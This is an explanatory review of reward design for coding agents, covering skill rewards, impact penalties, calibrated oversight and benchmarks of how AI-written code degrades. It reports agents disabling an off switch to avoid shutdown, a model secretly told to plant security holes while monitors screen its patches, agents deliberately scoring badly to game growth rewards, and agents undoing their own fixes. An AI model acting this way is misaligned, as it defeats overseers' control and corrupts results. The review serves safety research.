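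R_A is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the coding model used the skill. Another language model assigns this score from the record of the run, checking whether the skill's condition applied and whether the coding model followed the skill's instructions. The scoring model is told to give no credit for generally competent behavior. Without R_A, a skill that the coding model ignored could earn a reward if the run succeeded by luck.

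R_Q, also between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the skill as written. The judge answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the evidence supports every instruction and whether the skill would transfer to other projects, and R_Q is the share of yes answers. The weight λ (lambda) is 0.25, so a well-written skill that makes no difference can still earn up to 0.25. The researchers include R_Q because results on real tasks give sparse feedback.

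The table shows some invented cases for a skill with a quality score of 0.8, which contributes 0.2 to each reward.

| Case | Baseline b | Score with skill V | R_E | R_A | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard task, follows skill | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Solves a hard task, ignores skill | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Solves an easy task, follows skill | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
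| Fails a fairly easy task, follows skill | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.8 | −0.40 |

Training compares six skills written from the same evidence. Subtracting b matters because the coding model can try these skills on different tasks and may follow some more closely than others. Without b, a skill would earn a higher reward for being tried on an easy task. On a task that the coding model always solves, R_A × V would reward a skill merely for being followed, while R_A × (V − b) is zero. If the model tried all six skills on the same task and followed them equally closely, subtracting b would make no difference, because it would lower all six rewards by the same amount.

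### Results with and without the skills

Li and colleagues tested the skills on setting up software projects, fixing real software issues and solving problems in a terminal. Their average pass rate counts Python and Java setup separately.

| Source of the skills | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skills | 29.3% |
| Small model with fixed prompts | 29.7% |
| Small model after imitating a stronger model | 34.5% |
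| GPT-5.4-mini with fixed prompts | 35.3% |
| CODESKILL | 40.4% |

Reinforcement learning thus added almost 6 points to what the small model had learned by imitation. On the terminal problems, which were not part of training, the pass rate rose from 25.9 percent without skills to 36.5 percent with them, while skills from the imitation stage alone lowered it to 24.7 percent. The method also helped when GPT-5.4-mini did the coding, raising its average from 21.8 to 31.6 percent. This suggests that what CODESKILL learned is not limited to one coding model.

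The averages are less precise than they look because Python setup counts for a quarter of the total but has only 43 projects, of which the agent set up 3 without skills and 8 with them. CODESKILL also built its skill collection by going through the test tasks twice before the final evaluation. The agent could use skills from other tasks in the same benchmark, but not from the task it was working on. The results therefore show that experience carries over between similar tasks, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that meets each task for the first time as its work changes.

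The paper also doesn't isolate the effect of the counterfactual term. Its ablations, which remove parts of the system one at a time, cover the kinds of skill and the steps for revising and merging skills, but not the reward formula. So part of the gain from reinforcement learning could come from the quality score.

### Why rewarding growth fails

An agent that learns from experience should improve over time, but rewarding improvement directly can favor worse performance. Suppose the reward is the last score minus the first. An agent that scores 5, 6 and 7 on three tasks gets a reward of 2, while one that scores 8 on all three gets 0. Training would prefer the first agent, although it did worse on every task.

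The agent can raise this reward without learning anything, by doing the first task badly. Scores of 2, 8 and 8 give a growth of 6. Rewarding each improvement separately doesn't help, because the improvements add up to the same number: (6 − 5) + (7 − 6) = 7 − 5. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation, but its starting potential is harmless because the agent cannot affect it, whereas here the agent produces the starting score.

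The gap between scores on the first and fourth tasks in CoD also measures growth. It is informative because training rewarded the scores themselves, not the gap between them. An agent that deliberately failed the first task would lose reward on that task and gain nothing from the wider gap.

Comparing the agent's scores with a fixed, external baseline removes the incentive to start badly. Suppose a separate agent without notes has already scored 6 on each of the three tasks, and the reward is the sum of the differences from those scores. An agent that scores 5, 6 and 7 then receives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and one that scores 8, 8 and 8 receives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The agent cannot change the baseline, so it can increase its reward only by scoring higher. If the baseline were the agent's own recent average, a low score on one task would lower the baseline for later tasks, and the incentive to start badly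 would return.

### What a fixed comparison leaves open

CODESKILL's baseline is fixed in this sense, since the runs without skills happen before reinforcement learning starts. But the skill affects which baseline applies. For each skill, the system searches the training tasks for close matches to the skill's text and tests the skill on one of them. If the coding model solves a task half the time, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it fails all four baseline runs. The task's baseline is then 0, and a useless skill gets an average R_E of 0.5 on it. Training could therefore favor wording that matches such tasks. More baseline runs would reduce these errors but add computing time, and reinforcement learning already took about 210 hours on four high-end processors.

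Skills can also overfit to the tasks used for scoring. A skill that contains the solution to one training task would help on that task but be worthless elsewhere. The quality score discourages this by penalizing repository names and file paths, and the gains on the terminal problems suggest that it did not happen on a large scale. Testing a skill on a closely matching task also cannot show what happens when the system retrieves it for an unsuitable one. If the skill distracts the coding model but the model doesn't follow it, R_A is near zero and the harm hardly counts.

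Testing skills one at a time doesn't measure how well they work together. If two skills contain the same advice and each raises the pass rate on a task from 25 to 75 percent, each receives an average R_E of 0.5, even though having both is no better than having one. CODESKILL merges or drops overlapping skills, which cut the collection from 1,252 skills to 676 and raised the average pass rate by 0.8 points. However, decisions to add or drop a skill receive only a quality score, so the coding model is never run to check whether they improve the collection.

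The comparison also misses whatever the automatic check misses, such as the later cost of a quick patch that passes its tests.

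## Penalizing actions that reduce future options

An agent trained on chains of tasks learns to avoid a shortcut only if a chain includes a task that the shortcut makes harder. An *impact penalty* instead deducts reward for changing what the agent could still achieve, whichever tasks come next. Researchers developed these penalties in the late 2010s to prevent side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase on its way across a room. Most early experiments used *gridworlds*, small simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time.

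### Task reward minus a weighted change

The general formula is

R = r − w × d(s, s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures the change in what remains achievable, and the weight w sets the price of that change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why penalizing irreversible actions works better than banning them. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase in a few extra seconds, so even a modest penalty is enough to make it avoid breaking the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette will outweigh the penalty. A ban on all irreversible actions would protect the vase but also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

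In a hypothetical example, a software agent might later face any of three tasks, each worth 8 points if it leaves the code alone. A quick patch would reduce their values to 6, 5 and 4, an average loss of 3. The patch earns 10 points now, while a careful fix that doesn't affect the later tasks earns 7. If the penalty is the average loss multiplied by a weight w, the patch scores 10 − 3w and the fix scores 7, so the fix scores higher when w is greater than 1.

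The agent never has to do the later tasks, but the method still requires an estimate of their value. An ordinary value function is not enough because it assigns no value to options the agent won't use.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure options by which states the agent can still reach, and how quickly. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

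where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, and one that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

An obvious penalty would be the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. But this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* instead averages the losses over all states:

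d(s, s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

If an action moves a state from three steps away to five, the state's reachability falls from 0.73 to 0.59, which adds 0.14 to the sum before averaging. If the action puts the state out of reach, it adds the full 0.73. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty grows with the damage.

The researchers tested this in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Both routes make the exact starting position unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents with the simple penalty therefore took the shortcut, while agents with relative reachability took the longer route almost every time.

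The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of good behavior, which included the side effect. The results show how well each penalty can work with a good weight, but not how a designer would find that weight without already knowing the side effects. The exact calculation also compares every state with every other state. A world with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, and a real codebase has far more possible states.

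### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other goals that the agent might have. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) define the penalized reward as

R = r − w × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The division makes the penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards.

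The auxiliary rewards can be random. The researchers made each one by assigning every state in a gridworld a random number between 0 and 1. As few as five such rewards were enough, even though the agent was never told what counts as a side effect. They attribute this to different goals depending on many of the same things. Broken factory equipment, for example, makes almost any product harder to make. An agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

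The penalty weight w has a narrow useful range. When w was above 1, the agent never entered the goal square, because entering it ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty was then exactly w, so the net reward, 1 − w, was negative.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced by compressing what the agent saw into one number. They scored side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells unrelated to its task. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

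| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% of the usual amount |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

The higher rewards on two tasks are evidence that avoiding side effects doesn't always make an agent worse at its job. But the agents were playing levels they had trained on. In a separate test, side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although they stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards did not improve results as the researchers had expected from the gridworld experiments. The agent's behavior was also still sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at even higher values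 the agent stopped moving.

### Penalties on improvement

In the software example, the careful fix left the later tasks at 8 points each. Suppose it makes them easier, raising each to 9 points. Relative reachability ignores gains, so an agent with this kind of penalty still prefers the fix at any weight w above 1. AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Without AUP's rescaling, the fix scores 7 − w and the patch scores 10 − 3w, so the agent prefers the fix only if w exceeds 1.5.

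If a redesign also earned 7 now but raised each later task to 12, it would be a better fix but score worse. The mean change would be 4, so its score would be 7 − 4w, which is lower than the patch's at every weight. A penalty on any change therefore works against rewarding compound benefits.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's abilities, as well as losses, for a safety reason. Suppose the designers are about to shut an agent down to correct its goal. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve anything, but if it hides or disables the off switch, it keeps its abilities. That is a large gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Preserving the agent's ability to pursue the right goal is not enough if the designers can no longer give it that goal.

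Krakovna and colleagues tested such penalties in a gridworld where the agent could disable its off switch to get more time to reach its goal. They compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Agents penalized only for losses in reachability or utility disabled the switch, while agents penalized for gains as well as losses left it alone. This result depends on how the environment represents a shutdown, and it does not hold in a similar gridworld where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The researchers acknowledge that penalizing gains can prevent desirable changes.

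The safety argument concerns the agent's power to resist correction. A designer would like to penalize gains in that power but reward a careful fix that makes the code easier for anyone to change. AUP's formula cannot distinguish the two because both raise the auxiliary values.

### Choosing a baseline

The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. Agents with this baseline and a penalty based on reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, even though this earned no task reward. The researchers call this *interference*. In software, the same incentive would lead an agent to stop a colleague from deleting an obsolete module.

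Turner and colleagues saw a different failure in SafeLife, where they also tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three tasks in which little changed by itself, this penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can make the agent undo its own work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under several of the penalties, agents collected the reward and then put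 the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*. A software agent might similarly fix a crash, collect its reward for passing the tests and then restore the bug.

Relative reachability avoids offsetting if it ignores how long it takes to reach a state. The agent can still break the rescued vase at any time, so it has lost no options and receives no penalty. With discounting, a state with a broken vase counts as slightly less reachable because it is now a few steps further away, and that small loss is enough to cause offsetting.

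The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing for just that step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline also includes a rescued vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. But this comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent places a vase on the belt, it isn't penalized for the vase's future destruction, because the vase is still intact one step later. Nor is it penalized when the vase breaks two steps after that, because the vase would have broken whether or not the agent acted in the final step.

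*Inaction rollouts* fix this by simulating the future. A model of the environment runs forward from both the state after the action and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in either simulation. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it places the vase on the belt.

The off switch shows how much rollouts can change the penalty. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 point for each step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249, so the unscaled penalty without a rollout is 1. A rollout compares an agent that stays on with one that has shut down, so the penalty is about 250. This is why the version of AUP that Turner and colleagues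 ran without rollouts failed their off-switch test.

### Rewarding feasible future tasks

Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent some harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase also breaks in the new baseline, so the agent would get no reward for closing the door and saving the vase.

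The researchers therefore return to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. They also turn the penalty into a reward for keeping possible later tasks feasible. Each possible task is to reach one particular state, and its value Vᵢ(s) is the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps needed from state s. The extra reward is

F = w × D × average over tasks of Vᵢ(s)

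D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at every step before that, as if the task could end at any moment. This basic version creates the sushi problem again, because tasks that involve the sushi are feasible only while nobody has eaten it. The researchers solve it by capping each value at its baseline level. In an environment without randomness, the capped value is

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

The agent can't change Vᵢ(s′), so rewarding the smaller of the two numbers has the same effect as penalizing any shortfall below Vᵢ(s′). The capped reward therefore creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline. The researchers prove that, without a task reward, an agent cannot earn more by interfering than by doing nothing. The proof doesn't cover random environments. If a visitor has a 10 percent chance of knocking over a vase, the baseline should include the accident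 only when it would have happened anyway, and nobody can know this outside a simulation.

The table shows the average number of unwanted events per episode in four gridworlds. In the last one, the agent collects two coins and can trap two boxes against the walls.

| Extra reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Traps the box | Traps two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
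| For future tasks, without a cap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with a cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the task values still trapped an average of 1.04 boxes, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. It also broke the single vase in 12 percent of episodes, which the exact method never did.

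The cap prevents interference but also removes the reward for improvement. In the software example, later tasks are worth 8 by default, 5 on average after the patch, and 9 after the careful fix. The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Score for patch | Score for careful fix | Fix wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on losses | 10 − 3w | 7 | w > 1 |
| Penalty on any change | 10 − 3w | 7 − w | w > 1.5 |
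| Future-task reward without a cap | 10 + 5w | 7 + 9w | w > 0.75 |
| Future-task reward with a cap | 10 + 5w | 7 + 8w | w > 1 |

Only the uncapped reward gives an agent credit for the extra point on each later task. It would also give the agent an incentive to stop other people from making changes that limit the agent's options.

### Open difficulties in 2021

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the design choices, most of which still lacked a satisfactory answer. Doing nothing, for example, is a reasonable baseline for a cleaning robot but a disastrous one for a car on a highway. If the car would crash when its controller did nothing, the controller is not penalized for any damage that crash would have caused.

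Offsetting also remained unsolved. An agent should close a door that it opened on the way to its goal, but should not put a rescued vase back in danger. The stepwise baseline discourages both actions, while the inaction baseline encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested giving the task reward for every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose reward by undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear point of completion. A continuing reward could also outweigh the penalty for side effects, and it would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off after it finished.

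Small actions can also have large but harmless consequences. In a chaotic environment, moving around may eventually change the weather. An agent that can predict such effects in detail will see a large deviation after almost every action, and may do nothing at all. Lowering the weight of the penalty lets it act, but also weakens the penalty for serious damage. More accurate prediction makes the problem worse, although an agent needs to predict its side effects to avoid them.

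The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is good or bad. In the review's example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too. Auxiliary rewards could in principle express which changes are good, but the designer would have to specify them correctly, which is the problem impact penalties were supposed to avoid.

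Rollouts can misjudge an action because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its next move. A robot that jumps cannot plan its landing in such a simulation, so a safe jump looks like a fall. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

Finally, designers usually chose the penalty's weight by starting high and lowering it until the agent did something useful. The range of weights that allow useful work without harm may be very small, so lowering the weight in fixed steps can skip that range, taking the agent from doing nothing to causing damage.

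### Calibrating the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent works. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), does not train the agent. It chooses among the actions that an already trained agent proposes, using the score

U(a) − w × Σ|qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

U(a) is the agent's own rating of action a, and a₀ is a cautious default action. Each qᵢ is one overseer's score for an action. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a safety rule or anything else that produces a number, so the method does not need AUP's estimates of attainable utility.

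After each action, the method observes a loss ℓ between 0 (harmless) and 1 and updates the weight:

new w = w + η(ℓ − α)

The designer chooses α (alpha), the acceptable average loss, and η (eta), the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.285, and one harmless action lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to offset the increase from one fully harmful action, which matches the target of 1 in 20.

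This rule leads to a guarantee. Above some weight w_max, the penalty outweighs any advantage in the agent's own ratings, and the method always picks the default action. The default causes no loss by assumption, so the weight can rise above w_max by at most one step. After T actions, the total change in the weight is η times (total loss − αT). If the weight started at w₀, no higher than one step above w_max, it follows that

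average loss ≤ α + [(w_max − w₀)/η + 1] / T

If w_max is 3, w₀ is 0, η is 0.3 and α is 5 percent, the bound is 8.7 percent after 300 actions and 5.4 percent after 3,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

The guarantee requires that the default is always available and harmless, that every other action receives a different score from at least one overseer, and that the loss is visible after each action. Overman and Bayati show that a delay of up to D actions adds at most D/T to the bound, so a cost that appears fifty tasks later is manageable over thousands of tasks. Random errors in observing the loss fade over time, but a consistent error can shift the average permanently. If nobody ever records the later cost of a patch, the method treats the patch as harmless and lowers the weight.

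### Results with calibrated weights

The main experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch for each issue. In half of the cases on average, it had secret instructions to hide a security hole in the thorough patch. Ten calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every patch, and each call had access to only four random files from the project. The minimal patch was the default.

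| Choice of patch | Patches with a planted security hole | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always minimal | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO came close to every target, but much of this was due to the weight adjustment and little to the overseers. Choosing the thorough patch at random 9 percent of the time, and the minimal patch otherwise, would also have let through about 5 percent sabotaged patches and, by the figures in the table, solved about 13.5 percent of the issues. CCO solved roughly two more issues out of 300. However, CCO did not require knowing in advance how often the thorough patch was sabotaged, as the random choice would have.

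CCO also adapted when the frequency of sabotage changed. In a test where the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 percent, CCO with a 5 percent target let through 6.1 percent during the dangerous period. A majority vote among the overseers, with an adjustable threshold, let through 18.2 percent.

Overman and Bayati also tested CCO on two text-based adventure games that track ethical violations, with a 10 percent target. In one game, CCO reduced the violation rate from 21.5 to 10.9 percent and the average reward from 54 to 49. In the other, it reduced the violation rate from 30.0 to 8.2 percent and the average reward from 435 to 332. The games had no natural default action, so they used the option with the fewest violations according to the same language model that measured the loss, which almost guaranteed that the assumption of a safe default would hold.

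A gridworld experiment compared CCO with a fixed AUP weight. The agent crosses a board on which animals are common in summer and rare in winter, and each step onto an occupied square counts as a violation. At nearly the same violation rate, about 23 percent, CCO earned a reward of 70 and fixed AUP earned 62. In one winter example, the fixed-weight agent waited 33 steps in a row because its weight stayed the same when the danger fell.

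Like AUP, CCO penalizes absolute differences, so a patch that every overseer rates 3 points better than the default receives the same penalty as one that every overseer rates 3 points worse. Calibration does not remove this bias against improvements. It also controls only the average rate of harm, and Overman and Bayati warn that it is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Penalties for specific harms

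Some recent work on language-model agents penalizes particular harms instead of any loss of options. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that can do favors for one another that damage an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favors reduced the harm rate among favors designed as traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of favors instead of 77.5 percent. A penalty aimed at one harm can still discourage useful work, as penalties on any loss of options do.

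*RLVP* (2026) combines a reward for finishing a task with a penalty for breaking rules that a program can check, such as reading something before changing it and not repeating a refused request. On small system-administration and customer-service tasks, the trained agents almost never broke the rules and still had a high success rate. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth of their previous level. But the four-billion-parameter model rarely solved those tasks with or without the penalty, so this result is weak evidence about whether an agent can do difficult work while avoiding harm.

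Checkable rules do not require a baseline or an estimate of every future option, but the designer has to identify the harms in advance. For code, that means finding measurable signs that a change will make later work harder.

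## Measuring the future cost of AI-written code

Software is a good place to look for long-term consequences because each change to a program becomes the starting point for the next, and automated tests can check whether the next change works. Researchers can have an agent build on its own code over several tasks and see whether it does worse than it would with someone else's code.

Most tests of coding agents start every task from code that human developers wrote, so an agent's earlier shortcuts never make its later tasks harder. According to *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (2026), this can overstate success rates by as much as 20 percentage points compared with chains of dependent tasks.

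### Decline over repeated extensions

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a description of new features and adds them to its existing program. It has no memory of the earlier conversation, so it can learn about its past decisions only from the code. The descriptions specify only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests.

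In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds two more languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have to rewrite much of it twice.

The researchers tested 15 models. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the checkpoints, and no model got through a whole problem without a failure. This strict score includes the tests from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT 5.5 passed 28.1 percent of checkpoints when only the current checkpoint's tests counted, and 66.8 percent when only tests of features that the description explicitly mentions counted, just behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 67.3 percent. In June 2026, GPT 5.5 also led the leaderboard on *SlopCode Bench*, a page from Snorkel AI, which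 helped fund the benchmark. Its strict score there was lower by one checkpoint. Newer models have come out since, so the best agents can probably do better now.

Orlanski and colleagues also measure the quality of the code. *Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. It uses *cyclomatic complexity* (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one more than the number of decision points such as "if" statements and loops. Each function f has a mass of

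mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

and the program's erosion is

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) / (total mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a CC of 22 and 100 lines, and two functions with a CC of 5 and 25 lines each. Their masses are 220, 25 and 25, so erosion is 220/270, or 0.81.

*Verbosity* is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as storing a value in a variable that the program uses only once.

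Erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines and a CC of 13 to 240 lines and a CC of 92 by the eighth checkpoint. The agent had written the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options instead of handling all the options in one place.

On the same measures, 473 open-source Python projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. Erosion also grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' programs as it did per sampled change in the human projects. These rates are hard to compare because a checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while a human change may touch a few lines of a large one.

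The researchers then told three of the models to write cleaner code, for example by avoiding huge functions, long chains of "if" statements and unnecessary checks. The table compares this quality prompt with the plain one.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Strict score, plain prompt | Strict score, quality prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
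| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

The programs started cleaner with the prompt, but their quality then generally declined about as fast as without it. Only GPT 5.4 ended with cleaner code than it started with. The cleaner code was no more likely to pass the tests, and for GPT 5.5 it was clearly less likely.

### Giving later changes more weight

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that gives the most weight to an agent's latest results. Each of its 100 tasks uses an old and a newer version of a real project, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes apart. Agents have up to 20 rounds to develop the old version until it passes the newer one's tests. In each round, an architect agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, then a programmer agent changes the code to meet them.

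After each round, the current code passes n tests. If the old version passed n₀ and the newer one passes n*, the *normalized change* is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀ if n is below n₀

With n₀ = 80 and n* = 100, code that passes 90 tests scores 0.5, and code that passes 60 scores −0.25. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over N rounds:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

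Here γ is at least 1, and values above 1 give later rounds more weight, the opposite of a discount factor. Suppose a hasty agent scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 over four rounds, and a careful one scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. With γ = 1, the hasty agent has the higher weighted average, 0.45 to 0.425. With γ = 1.5, the careful one does, 0.49 to 0.45. Neither agent could gain by deliberately scoring low in early rounds, because a low early score still lowers the average.

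Chen and colleagues tested 18 models. Most of them caused a *regression*, meaning they broke at least one previously passing test, in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both from the Claude Opus series, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. EvoScore can hide these regressions because it counts only the total number of passing tests. An agent that fixes ten tests and breaks five gets the same score as one that fixes five and breaks none.

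A falling score could also mean either that the agent's code has become hard to change or that the remaining requirements are harder than the first ones. SlopCodeBench has the same ambiguity, since later checkpoints add features to a larger program.

### The same task from two starting points

To separate these explanations, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once starting from code with the developers' earlier changes and once from code with its own. The task, agent and tests stay the same, so any consistent difference must come from the inherited code. Five coding systems, each running on two language models, produced 1,996 such pairs of attempts.

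Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. The drop grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, which is consistent with a compounding effect, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

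The loss is larger if the agent must also pass the tests for all earlier tasks. The table uses this stricter standard.

| Later tasks | Number | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
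| Same, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

In two thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed earlier tests, and agents almost never repaired it. When the code passed those tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The last row excludes tasks that the agent's earlier work had solved by accident and a few that the researchers could not check.

Many of the inherited failures came from unfinished work. When agents built on their own code, they solved only about 43 percent of the first tasks on average, and each unsolved task left failing tests. In 28 percent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had made no valid change in the previous step.

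These failures also made new work harder. On the tests for the new task alone, agents whose code had failed earlier tests scored 7.6 points lower than when they started from the developers' code. In one project, the agent had to add a function that reads a patch from text. The agent's function split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text as well. The agent found and reused its faulty logic and failed again, but it succeeded when it started from the developers' code.

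The reversal in the last row has a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so Pan and colleagues conclude that any remaining disadvantage is at most half a point. This limit applies only to the stricter standard. On the new task alone, agents starting from their own passing code did 1.1 points worse, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better, so the code itself could still modestly reduce performance.

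### Whether untidy code is the right target

If most of the cost comes from failing tests, a penalty on untidy code might target the wrong thing. Pan and colleagues found no property of an agent's earlier change that made failure on the next task more likely, after checking properties including its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the program depended on it. Simpler changes were associated with more successes on tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code. But the analysis is based on only 53 tasks that the agent solved only from its own code and 36 that it solved only from the developers' code, and some of those differences must be chance because each version ran only once.

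The SlopCodeBench data also give little support for penalizing erosion. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak positive correlation with the cost of that checkpoint (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost.

For short sequences of small changes, training an agent to finish the current task and keep old tests passing would probably do more good than training it to write tidy code. Rewarding it for passing the current tests already discourages it from leaving a task unfinished.

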